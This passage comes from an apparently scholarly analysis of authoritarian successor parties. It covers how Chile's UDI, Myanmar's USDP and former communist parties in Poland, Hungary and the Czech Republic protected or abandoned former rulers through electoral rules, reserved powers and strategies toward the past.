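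The UDI was unhappy with these changes, but much of Guzmán's design survived. Nine of the 47 senators would be appointees, including former commanders of the armed forces and the police. The president could not dismiss serving commanders, and Pinochet would remain head of the army until 1998. Appointed mayors kept their posts until the first local elections in 1992. The military also had a guaranteed share of copper revenue. Chile's appointed senators were mostly retired officials, who looked more like ordinary politicians than the serving officers for whom Myanmar's generals later reserved seats.

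### How Guzmán won a Senate seat from third place

The regime had also written the electoral law. Each alliance ran a list of two candidates for a district's two seats. The top two lists won one seat each, which went to the more popular candidate on the list, unless the leading list doubled the vote of the next one and took both seats. The sociologist Rodrigo Baño writes that the designers meant to guarantee the regime's supporters a large bloc in Congress even if they were a minority.

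Guzmán himself benefited from this rule in 1989, when he ran for the Senate in western Santiago. Wikipedia's *48th National Congress of Chile* lists his result and that of the winner, Andrés Zaldívar. The other Concertación candidate was Ricardo Lagos, a moderate socialist.

| Candidate | List | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés Zaldívar | Concertación | 31.3% | Elected |
| Ricardo Lagos | Concertación | 30.6% | Not elected |
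| Jaime Guzmán | Right (UDI) | 17.2% | Elected |
| Miguel Otero | Right (RN) | about 15% | Not elected |

The Concertación list won 61.9 percent of the vote, with 31.3 percent for Zaldívar and 30.6 percent for Lagos. The right's list won about 32 percent, so the Concertación needed about 64 percent, twice that share, to take both seats. It fell a little short and won only one, which went to Zaldívar. The right's seat went to Guzmán because he had beaten Otero, the other candidate on its list. Lagos lost even though he had 399,408 votes to Guzmán's 224,302 in the count reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Chilean Opposition Scores More Victories in Congressional Vote*.

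The right needed Otero's votes to deny the Concertación the second seat. With only Guzmán's 17.2 percent, its list would have fallen far below the 31 percent required. The UDI therefore needed an alliance with RN, however badly the two parties got on.

The same thing happened across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Concertación won both seats in only 3 of the 19 Senate districts and 11 of the 60 lower-house districts, though both its candidates often outpolled their rivals on the right.

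The rule favoured the two largest lists, not the right in particular. In the lower house, the right won 48 of the 120 seats with 34 percent of the vote, and the Concertación won 69 with 51 percent. Each won about seven seats more than its proportional share, at the expense of smaller parties. The rule did protect the right from a landslide, since an opponent with a 17-point lead would probably have won a far larger majority in single-member districts.

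That protection works only for a party that expects at least a third of the vote. A party with 30 percent in every district would win no seats against a single rival list with 70 percent. Golkar, which won 22 percent in 1999, would have won few seats, if any, under this system if its opponents had united. The Chilean regime could estimate its support from the plebiscite, where its 44 percent left some room for error.

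The Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats and the right won 16, but the nine appointed senators gave the right a potential majority of 25 to 22. Changing the electoral law required four-sevenths of each chamber. The Concertación's 69 seats in the lower house were exactly enough, but in the Senate it was five votes short of the 27 it needed. Without the appointees, it would have needed only 22, the number it had. The appointees could therefore help the right block changes to the electoral law, and that law kept up the number of right-wing deputies and senators who could vote to keep the appointed seats.

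### The UDI's defence of the constitution after 1990

The UDI was open about its loyalty to the former dictatorship. In September 1990, on the first anniversary of the coup since the return to democracy, its leaders presented letters of gratitude to former members of the junta, including Pinochet. In Democracy Paradox's *James Loxton Explains Why Authoritarian Successor Parties Succeed in Democracies*, Loxton calls this one of the most provocative gestures imaginable. After left-wing militants assassinated Guzmán in April 1991, several of Pinochet's former ministers joined the party in solidarity.

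During the 1990s, the Concertación governments repeatedly proposed abolishing the appointed seats. Some RN leaders were willing to negotiate, but the UDI and much of RN voted against the proposals, and with the appointees' support they had enough votes to block them.

Pinochet had other protections. His regime's 1978 amnesty covered most crimes of its first five years, and judges used it to close many cases. When investigators looked into army payments to his son, he put troops on alert in December 1990, and in 1993 armed commandos appeared outside army headquarters in Santiago. The government dropped the matter. It is hard to separate the constitution's effect from the army's, but the constitution kept Pinochet in command of the army.

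Pinochet retired from the army in March 1998 and took the lifetime Senate seat that the constitution gave to former presidents who had served at least six years. A month later, Concertación deputies tried to remove him through impeachment, but the motion failed by 62 votes to 55. The UDI and RN opposed it, as did several Christian Democrats who feared the consequences for the transition. The arrangement had by then worked as Guzmán intended for eight years.

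Meanwhile, the party's share of the vote for the lower house rose from 9.8 percent in 1989 to 12.1 percent in 1993 and 14.5 percent in 1997. In 2001 it reached 25.2 percent, which made the UDI the largest party in Chile, ahead of the Christian Democrats and far ahead of RN. It did best in the richest districts of Santiago but also did well in poor ones, where its organizers had begun work in 1983.

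### Pinochet's arrest and prosecution

The Chilean constitution did not protect Pinochet after his arrest in London in October 1998. The House of Lords ruled in March 1999 that a former head of state had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after Britain ratified the international convention against it. Chile's government, led by a president from the Concertación, argued that only Chilean courts should try him. After 503 days, the British home secretary released him on health grounds, and he flew home in March 2000.

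By then Pinochet was no longer safe from prosecution in Chile. Juan Guzmán Tapia, a judge in Santiago, had opened an investigation in January 1998, months before the arrest in London. Judicial reform had begun to replace Supreme Court judges from the dictatorship. Judges had also found a way around the amnesty. If a victim's body had not been found, they could treat the disappearance as an ongoing kidnapping, which the amnesty did not cover because the crime had not ended before the cut-off date.

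Soon after Pinochet's return, Congress tried to help him by creating a special status for former presidents that let him give up his seat without losing immunity. But in Chile the courts decide whether to lift a legislator's or former president's immunity, so the UDI's seats in Congress gave it no vote on the matter. The Supreme Court lifted Pinochet's immunity in August 2000, and Guzmán Tapia charged him over the Caravan of Death, an army squad that had toured the country in 1973 killing political prisoners.

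Illness stopped Pinochet's trial, as it had Suharto's. The courts suspended it in 2001 because he had dementia, and ended it in 2002. He then resigned from the Senate. But he gave a lucid television interview the next year, and in 2004 a US Senate investigation found that he had hidden millions of dollars at Riggs Bank in Washington. Judges lifted his immunity again, declared him fit for trial and put him under house arrest more than once. He was still facing charges in several cases when he died on 10 December 2006, and had never been convicted.

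Pinochet had eight years of near-complete safety and never served a prison sentence. But he spent much of his last eight years under arrest or investigation, while his old supporters' party was winning more votes than ever. Joaquín Lavín of the UDI came within three points of beating Lagos for the presidency in January 2000, while Pinochet was still detained in Britain. Lavín had campaigned on jobs and crime and kept his distance from Pinochet.

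### How Chile removed the protections

In 2005 the UDI agreed to abolish the appointed Senate seats, whose holders were no longer reliable allies. Such a reserved power protects an old regime only while its allies make the appointments. In Chile, elected presidents chose some of the appointees, and former presidents who had served six years received seats for life, so each Concertación government was likely to add its own allies. Eduardo Frei had taken a life seat in 2000, and Lagos would have been next.

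Congress approved the reform almost unanimously. The reform abolished all unelected seats from March 2006, let the president dismiss military commanders and reduced the security council to an advisory role. President Lagos, who had lost to Guzmán in 1989 despite winning far more votes, signed it.

The UDI defended the electoral law for longer because it still benefited from it. The two-seat system applied to seven congressional elections, from 1989 to 2013. Michelle Bachelet's government replaced it in 2015 with proportional representation in larger districts, overcoming the UDI's opposition with a few votes from outside the governing coalition. From 2017, voters elected 155 deputies under the new rules, and the Senate grew in stages to 50 members.

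The constitution has lasted, though heavily amended. In 2020, 78 percent of voters chose to replace it, but voters then rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and a conservative one in December 2023.

### The UDI and José Antonio Kast's Republicans

The Republican Party, not the UDI, led the drafting of the conservative text, according to Wikipedia's *Republican Party of Chile*. Its founder, José Antonio Kast, had belonged to the UDI for 20 years and served as a deputy. His elder brother Miguel had run Pinochet's planning agency. Kast resigned from the UDI in 2016, came fourth in the 2017 presidential election with nearly 8 percent of the vote, and founded the Republicans in 2019. In the 2021 presidential election, he led the first round with 28 percent but lost the runoff.

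The end of the two-seat system probably made this easier. Under the old rule, a rival list on the right would have split the vote and might have let the left win both seats, so a politician like Kast had good reason to stay in the alliance. With proportional representation, a new party could win seats on its own.

The UDI's presidential candidate in 2025 was Evelyn Matthei, the daughter of the general who had conceded the plebiscite. She finished fifth in the first round on 16 November, with about 12 percent. Jeannette Jara, a Communist, led with 26.8 percent, and Kast followed with 23.9, according to International IDEA's *Chile* (2025). Matthei then endorsed Kast, who won the runoff on 14 December by 58.2 percent to 41.8, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Informe post electoral* (2025).

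The UDI also lost its leading place on the right in Congress. Kast's alliance won 23.0 percent of the vote for the lower house and 25.4 percent for the Senate, ahead of the list that included the UDI and RN, according to Adnkronos' *Chile, legislative elections*. The Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2025), a think tank named after the UDI's founder, acknowledged that the traditional parties had until then dominated the right unchallenged and had now suffered losses.

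Kast took office on 11 March 2026 and gave up the leadership of his party, the Republicans. Like Prabowo's Gerindra in Indonesia, the party is too young to count as a successor party by Loxton's rules, although a longtime UDI member founded it. According to Wikipedia's *Republican Party of Chile*, it has 31 of the 155 deputies but only 5 of the 50 senators at the end of 2026. The right won 25 Senate seats, so Kast still needs senators from the UDI and RN to pass laws.

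## When the party loses and the army returns: the USDP in Myanmar

Like Pinochet's regime, Myanmar's generals prepared their exit with a party and a constitution, which they made even harder to change than Chile's. But their party, the USDP, lost heavily in both general elections in which it faced its main rival. The army accepted the first defeat, in 2015, but seized power in February 2021 after the second.

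### From mass organization to party

The army had dominated Myanmar since 1962, and in 1990 it held a multi-party election. The National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won 60 percent of the vote and 392 seats. The National Unity Party won 21 percent of the vote but only 10 seats. It was the previous dictatorship's party under a new name, as Carnegie Endowment's *Myanmar's Political Parties and Personalities* (2015) notes. The generals ignored the result and stayed in power.

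In 1993, the dictator Than Shwe ordered the creation of the Union Solidarity and Development Association, according to The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news magazine. The association was a mass organization that did not contest elections. It had offices in townships across the country and, according to The Myanmar Times (2015), a reputation for keeping watch on the population.

The generals turned the association into a party shortly before the November 2010 election. Thein Sein, the prime minister, and other senior officers retired from the army and founded the USDP that April. In July, the association dissolved itself and handed over its offices, money and a group of companies to the party. The USDP therefore began with a nationwide organization and plenty of funds, two of the assets that Loxton counts as authoritarian inheritance. But it lacked a good brand. The economy had done very badly under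 military rule, so the party had no "sellable past", as New Mandala puts it.

The NLD boycotted the 2010 election, and the USDP won 58 percent of the vote. Than Shwe retired the next year, Thein Sein became president, and General Min Aung Hlaing took command of the army.

### The army's powers under the 2008 constitution

The generals had already written a new constitution and had it approved in a referendum in May 2008. It reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers chosen by the commander-in-chief, 110 of 440 in the lower house and 56 of 224 in the upper.

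A constitutional amendment needed the votes of more than 75 percent of all members of parliament, or at least 499 of 664. Voters elected only 498 members, so the officers in the other seats could block a change even if every elected member supported it. Myanmar's army therefore needed no party to protect the constitution, whereas Chile's appointed senators could do so only together with the right's elected senators.

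The commander-in-chief also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, so the army controlled the police. Another clause gave members of the former junta immunity for their acts in office. In a state of emergency, the president could transfer all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief.

The army did need the party to choose the president. The elected members of each house nominated one candidate, the officers nominated a third, and the whole parliament then voted. The two losers became vice presidents, so the army was sure of at least one of the three posts. Because the officers had 166 votes, the army's allies needed only 167 of the 498 elected seats, about a third, to give them a joint majority and the power to choose the president.

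Suu Kyi could not become president herself, because the constitution excluded anyone whose spouse or children were foreign citizens, and her late husband and two sons were British.

### Votes and seats from 2010 to 2026

The table gives the USDP's results in the lower house.

| Election | Main rival | USDP votes | Share of votes | Seats | Share of elected seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NLD boycotted | 11.9 million | 58.4% | 259 | nearly 80% |
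| 2015 | NLD took part | 6.3 million | 28.3% | 30 | 9% |
| 2020 | NLD took part | 5.8 million | 21.9% | 26 | 8% |
| 2025–26 | NLD dissolved | 5.8 million | 44.2% | 231 | 88% |

The USDP won 388 seats across both houses in 2010. Against the NLD, it won 41 in 2015 and 33 in 2020, well short of the 167 it needed each time.

The USDP won so few seats partly because each constituency elected one member, and the candidate with the most votes won. Under this system, a party that comes second almost everywhere wins almost no seats. In 2015, the NLD won nearly 60 percent of the vote and 79 percent of the elected seats.

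The USDP's 28 percent in 2015 was a larger share than Golkar has won in any free election. Golkar got a place in government because Indonesia used proportional representation and no party had a majority. If Myanmar had allocated the 491 seats filled in 2015 in proportion to votes, the USDP would have won about 139. Together with the officers, it would have had 305 votes in a parliament of 657, 24 short of a majority. It could have sought the rest from the small ethnic parties.

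The upper house approved proportional representation in 2014, but the lower house dropped the idea as unconstitutional. The USDP controlled both houses at the time, so it passed up a reform that would have saved it about a hundred seats. Pinochet's regime, by contrast, had designed its electoral system expecting its side to lose.

The generals could have judged their support better from other elections. In 1990, the earlier regime party won 21 percent of the vote, very close to the USDP's share thirty years later. The NLD contested the 2012 by-elections and won almost every available seat. Anyone who relied on these two results instead of the USDP's 58 percent in 2010 would have expected a heavy defeat.

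### The removal of Shwe Mann

The party's leaders were also divided before the 2015 election. Shwe Mann, who had been the third-ranking general in Than Shwe's junta, became speaker of the lower house in 2011 and replaced Thein Sein as party chairman in 2013. He wanted to be president, and he began to work with Suu Kyi. In June 2015, he let parliament vote on a proposal to lower the threshold for constitutional amendments from 75 to 70 percent. This would have ended the army's veto, but the officers in parliament blocked it. He also left many recently retired officers off the party's list of candidates.

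On the night of 12 August 2015, security forces surrounded the party's headquarters in the capital, Naypyidaw. By morning, Thein Sein's faction had removed Shwe Mann and the party's general secretary. Shwe Mann lost his seat that November.

Unlike the USDP, Golkar freed itself from its former ruler's control, breaking with Suharto in 1998, so its leaders could bargain independently with new presidents. The purge of Shwe Mann showed voters and party members that the army's allies could remove a USDP chairman who compromised with the opposition, even though compromise might have won the party some influence after a defeat. The Irrawaddy attributed the 2015 result to the public's hatred of the former military regime and its view that the party was inseparable from that regime.

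### Why the army accepted defeat in 2015

According to *The New Configuration of Power*, USDP and army leaders soon signalled that they accepted the NLD's victory. The two sides set up an eight-member committee to prepare the transfer of power, which took place on 30 March 2016.

The army could accept the USDP's defeat because it kept almost everything it cared about, including its veto, its three ministries, its companies and a vice president. Its candidate for president, Myint Swe, got 213 votes and became a vice president under Htin Kyaw, an ally of Suu Kyi. Min Aung Hlaing remained commander-in-chief and could expect to stay for several more years. The generals could also hope that the NLD would disappoint its voters and that the USDP would recover by 2020.

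The exit worked well for Than Shwe. He had led a brutal regime for almost two decades, yet he lived undisturbed in retirement while his party was losing, and Suu Kyi visited him in December 2015. No NLD government could have tried him without the cooperation of the army and the police, which the army controlled. His party contributed little to his safety, so his case is better evidence that reserved powers protect former rulers than that successor parties do.

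### From the 2020 election to the coup

In November 2020, the NLD won 396 seats, 83 percent of those elected. The USDP refused to recognise the result, and the Lowy Institute (2020) called this refusal troubling. The army alleged 8.6 million irregularities in the voter lists, but the election commission rejected the allegations on 28 January 2021.

On 1 February, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi, President Win Myint and other NLD leaders. Myint Swe, still vice president, became acting president, declared a state of emergency and transferred power to Min Aung Hlaing. The army used a vice presidency and an emergency clause that it had written into the constitution for itself, but the constitution did not allow it to create the vacancy by arresting the president.

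There are four main explanations for the coup, and they are compatible with one another.

The army said it seized power because of election fraud. Domestic and foreign observers found the election credible and saw no significant anomalies. One flaw was that the authorities cancelled voting in 15 whole townships and in hundreds of village tracts elsewhere, citing security. The army alleged 8.6 million irregularities in the voter lists, but an error in a list doesn't mean that someone cast a false ballot. Even if all 8.6 million had been false votes for the NLD, it would still have been ahead, because it won about three times as many votes as the USDP's 5.8 million. And if the generals had only wanted a clean election, they could have held one quickly, but they extended the emergency seven times and waited almost five years.

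A second explanation is that the generals had misjudged the party's support. They could treat the 2015 defeat as a protest against decades of military rule, but after five years of an NLD government the USDP's share fell by another six points. New Mandala had already called a USDP victory in 2020 a remote prospect. Misjudgment can explain why the generals were shocked and why they lost hope of returning through elections, but not why they preferred a coup to another term in opposition with their powers intact.

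Fear of losing those powers might explain that. The veto itself was safe, because the NLD could not get 499 elected members however many elections it won. But the NLD had found ways around the constitution. In 2016, it created the post of state counsellor, which let Suu Kyi run the government without being president. In 2018, it moved the department that ran local administration out of the army's home ministry. In early 2020, it proposed to reduce the officers' share of seats in stages, but the officers voted this down. In a second term, the NLD could have eroded the army's powers further through ordinary laws, which the army could not block. But the NLD won only six more seats in 2020 than in the previous election, so the danger to the army was not much greater than before.

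The last explanation is that Min Aung Hlaing wanted to protect himself. He was due to retire in July 2021, when he would turn 65. United Nations investigators had called for his prosecution for genocide over the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. He would have kept some protection as president, but the USDP won only 33 seats, too few to get him the post.

Min Aung Hlaing's approaching retirement best explains the timing of the 2021 coup. The army's veto over constitutional change was as strong in 2021 as in 2016, and the USDP had lost badly both times, but the commander was about to lose his post only in 2021. His later move to the presidency also fits this account. It doesn't explain why the other officers obeyed him, and they may have cared more about the army's position than his. Nobody outside the high command knows how much each motive mattered.

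The constitution protected the army as an institution far better than it protected Min Aung Hlaing, whose protection depended on his post. He was therefore among those with the most to lose from the transition, and he was also the general most able to reverse it.

### The election of 2025–26

The regime held its election in three rounds, on 28 December 2025 and 11 and 25 January 2026. It had already removed the opposition. A law of January 2023 required national parties to have 100,000 members, up from 1,000, and to re-register within 60 days. The NLD refused, and the election commission dissolved it and 39 other parties in March 2023. FIDH's *From Sham to Scam* (2026), a briefing from human rights campaigners, calculates that the excluded parties had won over 90 percent of the seats in 2020.

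Civil war also kept much of the country from voting. Burma News International's *Ballots Without Choice* (2026) counts 263 townships with voting and 67 without. Even in the 263, there was no voting in 216 wards and 3,682 village tracts. Only two of the nine townships in Chin State and three of the 17 in Rakhine State took part. According to ABC News, Min Aung Hlaing later promised special elections in 2027 in constituencies across 102 townships. This figure may be higher than 67 because it includes townships where only some people could vote.

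The official electorate was 24.1 million. Burma News International compares this with 37 to 38 million in 2020 and concludes that more than 13 million people lost their vote. Using an estimate of 35 million eligible voters, FIDH puts the number who lost their vote at about 10.5 million. Both say roughly 13 million people voted, or 54 percent of the official electorate.

The USDP won 231 of the 263 lower-house seats filled and 108 of the 157 in the upper house. It ran unopposed in 28 constituencies across the national and regional parliaments. Its lower-house vote was about 85,000 lower than in 2020, when it won 26 seats. The smaller electorate makes the two totals hard to compare, but the party did not need more votes than in 2020 to win a landslide.

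Even the official total probably overstates the USDP's support. FIDH describes officials threatening people with conscription, dismissal or the loss of travel documents if they did not vote. Three rival parties complained about advance ballots, which people cast before polling day, often under official supervision. In the first round, advance ballots made up 17 percent of the USDP's votes and more than half in some constituencies, according to a monitoring group cited by The Irrawaddy. In Mongpan township, Shan State, nearly 2,000 advance ballots overturned a local party's lead. Critics of the election also faced prison. By late January, the regime had charged 404 people under a new law to protect the election, and the longest sentence was 49 years.

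This time the regime introduced proportional representation, but only for half the elected seats in the upper house. With the NLD absent, the winner-takes-all rule in the lower house now favoured the USDP. The National Unity Party, which had lost badly in 1990, came second with 13 percent of the vote and won four seats.

### Min Aung Hlaing and the party in 2026

The constitution barred the commander-in-chief from belonging to a party and required Min Aung Hlaing to leave the army to become president. He gave up his command on 30 March 2026, after 15 years, and took office on 10 April, according to DVB.

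The USDP had 339 elected members in a parliament of 586, so it could have chosen a president without the army's votes, but it accepted Min Aung Hlaing as president. Khin Yi, the party's chairman and a former police chief, became speaker of the lower house. Some party members reportedly resented that he had not become president.

Min Aung Hlaing then tried to bring the party under closer control. *Myanmar military proxy USDP postpones congress amid leadership rivalry* (Aung Zay and Sa Tun Aung, 2026) reported that a leadership dispute had forced the party to postpone a congress planned for September. The new chairman would reportedly be Aung Lin Dwe, the speaker of the upper house and a close ally of the president.

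The congress met on 19 and 20 September and re-elected Khin Yi. According to DVB, it was the first congress since 2011 at which the party had kept its chairman. A person close to the party told Radio Free Asia (2026) that there had been hard bargaining, and thought Min Aung Hlaing had given way to avoid an ugly public quarrel. The source also suggested that Khin Yi could still retire on health grounds before the next election, in 2030. Two former lieutenant generals close to the president joined or stayed on the 46-member executive committee. The party's spokesman announced that Min Aung Hlaing was now a member, but did not disclose a title for him, and denied any tension with Khin Yi.

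The evidence for the dispute comes mainly from anonymous insiders and media opposed to the regime, so the details are uncertain. Khin Yi had taken over the party in 2022 as a Min Aung Hlaing loyalist. If the reports are right, he acquired interests and supporters of his own in only four years. A retired ruler would have even less control over such a party than a sitting president does.

### Whether the USDP was ever a successor party

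Loxton's definition requires a party to operate after a transition to democracy, and it is debatable whether Myanmar ever had one.

From 2010 to early 2016, the USDP was not yet a successor party, because it was the ruling party of a regime that had won power in an election that its main opponent did not contest. From the handover in March 2016 to the coup in February 2021, it competed against an elected government and could not fix election results. If those years count as democracy, the USDP was a successor party for just under five years.

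The argument against counting Myanmar as a democracy is that voters could never remove the army from parliament or from the three ministries it controlled. But Chile also had unelected senators and a commander whom presidents could not dismiss, and Loxton still counts it as a democracy after 1990. The two cases differ in degree, because Chile's elected parties were able to negotiate the appointed seats away in 2005, while Myanmar's could not remove the army's seats without the officers' consent.

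Since the coup, the USDP has been the official party of a military-backed regime. It could become a successor party again if Myanmar democratized and the party survived. Its results in 2015 and 2020 are the best available evidence of how it would do in a free election, and its 339 seats are no guide.

### Warning signs before the coup

Two weaknesses in the generals' exit were visible years before 2021.

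One problem for Myanmar's generals was that they relied on the USDP, a party that had never faced its strongest rival in a fair election. An adviser can check for this problem by asking when a party last competed against its strongest rival with a secret ballot and an independent count, and how the regime's earlier parties performed. Indonesia's Golkar was also untested before 1999, but new presidents still needed its support after it lost. An untested party is much more dangerous to a transition if losing leaves it with almost no bargaining power.

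The other weakness was that the army kept the means to take power back. The veto and the immunity clause could only stop a new government from acting against the generals. The emergency clause, control of the police and the army's freedom from civilian authority could return the generals to office, so an observer in 2016 should have worried more about these.

These powers reverse the usual commitment problem. The NLD had to trust the generals to respect election results and could not punish them if they didn't. It kept its side of the bargain well enough that Than Shwe was never tried, but the army arrested the party's leaders anyway.

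If the army had lost its means of retaking power at the start, the generals would probably have stayed in office, because only the NLD's promises and a weak party would have protected them. A more durable design might have reduced those means on a fixed timetable, for example by moving the police to a civilian ministry after one parliamentary term and requiring elected members to approve any state of emergency. Myanmar's army was as able to seize power after ten years as at the beginning, although Albertus and Menaldo expect the threat of a coup to fade with time.

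Taking power back also hurt the generals. The coup started a nationwide war, and FIDH estimates that the regime controls less than half the country. ACLED's *Myanmar's military elections will not lead to peace or improvement* (2026) found that the new government lacked the means to calm the conflict. Min Aung Hlaing has the presidency he wanted, but he had to hand command of the army to Ye Win Oo, who now has the same means of removing a president that Min Aung Hlaing had as commander.

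## Keeping the party electable and loyal to its founders

Myanmar's generals kept control of the Union Solidarity and Development Party, and this probably lost the party votes. A successor party that becomes independent of its founders can win more support, but it may have to disown the people who were counting on its protection.

Suppose a party needs 34 percent of the seats to block an amendment that would end the old ruler's immunity. If it defended him, it would win only 28 percent. It would win 38 percent if it condemned him, but it would then have told its voters that he deserves no help. Golkar broke with Suharto, and the UDI gradually distanced itself from Pinochet, in response to this kind of pressure.

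Loxton identifies four ways successor parties handle an unpopular past. They can apologize for it, play it down, blame one dictator while praising another, or celebrate it. He discusses these mainly as ways to win votes, but a strategy that wins votes may still leave the former ruler exposed.

### Apology and protection in Poland

Poland's ruling communist party dissolved itself in 1990, and most of its activists founded a social democratic party that rejected communist ideology. Loxton calls this approach contrition, in which a party changes its name, programme and leaders and denounces the old regime's crimes. Other Polish parties were slow to believe that the new party had changed. Pacześniak (2026) writes in *Social Democracy in Poland* that they kept its deputies from heading any parliamentary committee between 1991 and 1993. But its electoral alliance, the Democratic Left Alliance (SLD),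 came first in the 1993 election and entered government.

Despite its contrition, the Polish party continued to protect former rulers in parliament. RFE/RL (1996) reported that in October 1996, deputies voted 211 to 146 not to prosecute General Jaruzelski and other communist leaders for imposing martial law in 1981. The committee that investigated the case had 13 members from the former communists and their Peasant Party allies and five from the opposition. According to RFE/RL, all but one of the 13 voted to drop the case.

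Former communists also protected their people by passing mild lustration laws against them. Lustration laws screen politicians and officials for past work with the secret police, then ban collaborators from office or expose them. Parliaments dominated by former communists passed such laws in Hungary in 1996 and Poland in 1997. *A Model of Strategic Preemption* (Kaminski and Nalepa 2014) explains why a party might pass a mild law against its own people when it expects to lose the next election.

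Their model places each law on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 1 (the harshest). Suppose the former communists want 0, their opponents want 1, and a moderate with the deciding vote in the next parliament wants 0.3. If the former communists leave office without passing a law, their opponents can propose one just below 0.6. The moderate will accept it, because it is slightly closer to 0.3 than having no law. If the former communists have already passed a law at 0.3, the moderate will reject anything harsher. The Hungarian law covered only about 600 people, whereas a Czech law of 1991 required more than 420,000 to obtain certificates.

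This tactic fails if hardliners win a majority of their own, and no law binds later parliaments. In Poland, the treatment of the old elite followed the party's fortunes fairly closely:

| Election | SLD's vote | Position afterward | Treatment of former officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12% | Opposition | A committee investigates martial law |
| 1993 | 20% | Government | Parliament votes against prosecution |
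| 1997 | 27% | Opposition | A new state institute gets power to prosecute communist-era crimes |
| 2001 | 41% | Government | Ministers show little interest in trials |
| 2005 | 11% | Opposition | The institute charges Jaruzelski |
| 2015 | 7.6%, in a joint list | No seats | Parliament cuts former security officers' pensions |

The Sun Journal reported that Jaruzelski, then 83, faced up to 11 years in prison. He died in May 2014, before the trial ended. The court then closed his case, according to the IPN, the institute that had charged him.

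In 2015, the SLD's joint list narrowly missed the 8 percent threshold for coalitions. Votes for lists that fell short won no seats, which helped the right-wing Law and Justice party win a majority with 38 percent of the vote. The harsher policy that followed included bans on former security staff and collaborators holding certain public offices. In *Belated Retribution*, Krotoszyński (2022) criticizes this policy as a breach of Poland's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

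### Grzymała-Busse's two findings

*Redeeming the Communist Past* (Grzymała-Busse 2002) compares the former ruling parties of Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to explain why parties like Poland's recovered so quickly. Grzymała-Busse argues that successful parties drew on their leaders' experience and expertise, which she calls "portable skills", and on "usable pasts", the parts of their record that appealed to voters.

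Under communism, the Polish and Hungarian ruling parties had promoted young activists, experimented with policy and negotiated with a hostile society, so many of their politicians already knew how to bargain and adapt. After 1989, both parties broke visibly with the past and soon returned to power. The Czech party kept its communist name and did worse in the early years.

However, her later study, *Hoist on their own petards?*, used data on 81 countries from 1945 to 2015 and found that reinvented parties eventually suffered the worst electoral losses. Stanford News' *Stanford study examines political reckoning of authoritarians in the face of crises* summarizes her explanation. The reinvented parties attracted ambitious newcomers, many of them opportunists, whose scandals ruined the parties' credibility. Voters were especially harsh because these parties had campaigned on their competence.

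Hungary's Socialists won 43 percent of the vote in 2006, then lost heavily in 2010 after accusations of deception and mismanagement. By 2022, they held ten of the 199 seats in parliament. The collapse of Poland's SLD began in December 2002 with a corruption scandal over a broadcasting law. According to Stanford News, the party dissolved in 2011, but Pacześniak traces it to 2021, when it merged with a younger party to form the New Left. The New Left won 26 of 460 seats in 2023, and its candidate won 4 percent in the 2025 presidential election. As of 2026, it is the smallest partner in Donald Tusk's government.

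The Czech Communists remained a serious electoral force for longer. *The Crisis of the Left in the Czech Republic, a Party-Elite Perspective* describes about two decades of stable support, which was unique in the region for a largely unreformed communist party. They won 18.5 percent of the vote in 2002, but less than 4 percent in 2021, when they lost all their seats. In 2025, the alliance they led won 4.3 percent and again missed the threshold for entering parliament. Grzymała-Busse told Emerging Europe that more attractive extremists had replaced the orthodox parties, while the reformed ones had suffered from the same hostility to incumbents as other centrist parties.

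That hostility makes it hard to blame the collapses on contrition itself. The Polish and Hungarian parties governed, so voters could punish them for corruption and unpopular reforms. The Czech party avoided this risk because it never held a ministry after the transition. *The Sunset of Social Democracy in East-Central Europe* attributes part of the Hungarian party's decline to a rival, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, which was better organized.

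An outgoing ruler may benefit more from a party that wins power early than from one that survives for a long time. The SLD was in government for eight of the 12 years from 1993 to 2005, when Jaruzelski was in his seventies and early eighties. Former dictators in Albertus and Menaldo's study lived for about 16 years after leaving office, and prosecutors charged Jaruzelski just over 15 years after he left. The typical ruler would therefore have lived through most of the party's good years and little of its decline.

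The Czech party's steady vote helped its old leaders less because other parties would not govern with it. In December 1989 the party expelled Miloš Jakeš, who had led it until the month before. He later stood trial for treason over the Soviet invasion of 1968 and was acquitted in 2002.

### Playing the past down in Brazil and El Salvador

The second strategy Loxton describes is obfuscation. Brazil's Liberal Front Party (PFL) was full of politicians who had served the military regime, but its founders had left the regime's official party, the PDS, a few months before the generals handed over power in 1985. They could therefore present themselves as having helped end the dictatorship. In 2007, the party renamed itself "Democrats".

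A party that avoids discussing the past has little reason to demand trials. Brazil's 1979 amnesty remained in force, and none of the military presidents stood trial. But little of this can be attributed to the PFL, because the amnesty predated the party and the army remained powerful.

El Salvador's ARENA denied that its founder, Roberto D'Aubuisson, had organized death squads. A party that denies past crimes can protect the accused more reliably than one that apologizes for them, because a trial might produce evidence that contradicts the party's story. In March 1993, a United Nations commission found that D'Aubuisson had ordered the murder of Archbishop Óscar Romero. Within a week, an ARENA-led legislature passed a broad amnesty. D'Aubuisson had died the year before, but the amnesty protected others until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2016.

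### Blaming the last dictator in Panama

Loxton calls the third strategy scapegoating. Panama's Democratic Revolutionary Party (PRD) was the official party of two military rulers, Omar Torrijos and Manuel Noriega. Torrijos, who founded it in 1979 and died in 1981, was popular because he had raised social spending and secured a treaty giving Panama control of its canal. Noriega, his eventual successor, became notorious for brutality and corruption, and American troops overthrew him in an invasion that began in December 1989.

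The PRD's candidate, Ernesto Pérez Balladares, won the 1994 presidential election after a campaign in which he called Torrijos a hero and Noriega "an opportunist, a traitor and a disgrace to the country". Noriega was then in an American prison for drug trafficking. He was later imprisoned in France and Panama, and died in 2017 still serving his sentences. The PRD won the presidency again in 2004, with Torrijos's son Martín, and in 2019, but its candidate took about 6 percent of the vote in 2024.

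Tunisia's Nidaa Tounes used the same strategy. Its founder, Beji Caid Essebsi, opened his successful 2014 presidential campaign at the mausoleum of Habib Bourguiba, the country's first president. The party distanced itself from Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, whom protesters had driven out in 2011 and who died in exile in Saudi Arabia.

In both countries, the party praised a dead ruler and blamed the most recent one, who was still alive. A ruler negotiating his exit will be the most recent one, so he should worry if his party has an admired predecessor to praise. His ministers have much less to fear from scapegoating, because it lets them blame the regime's crimes on him alone.

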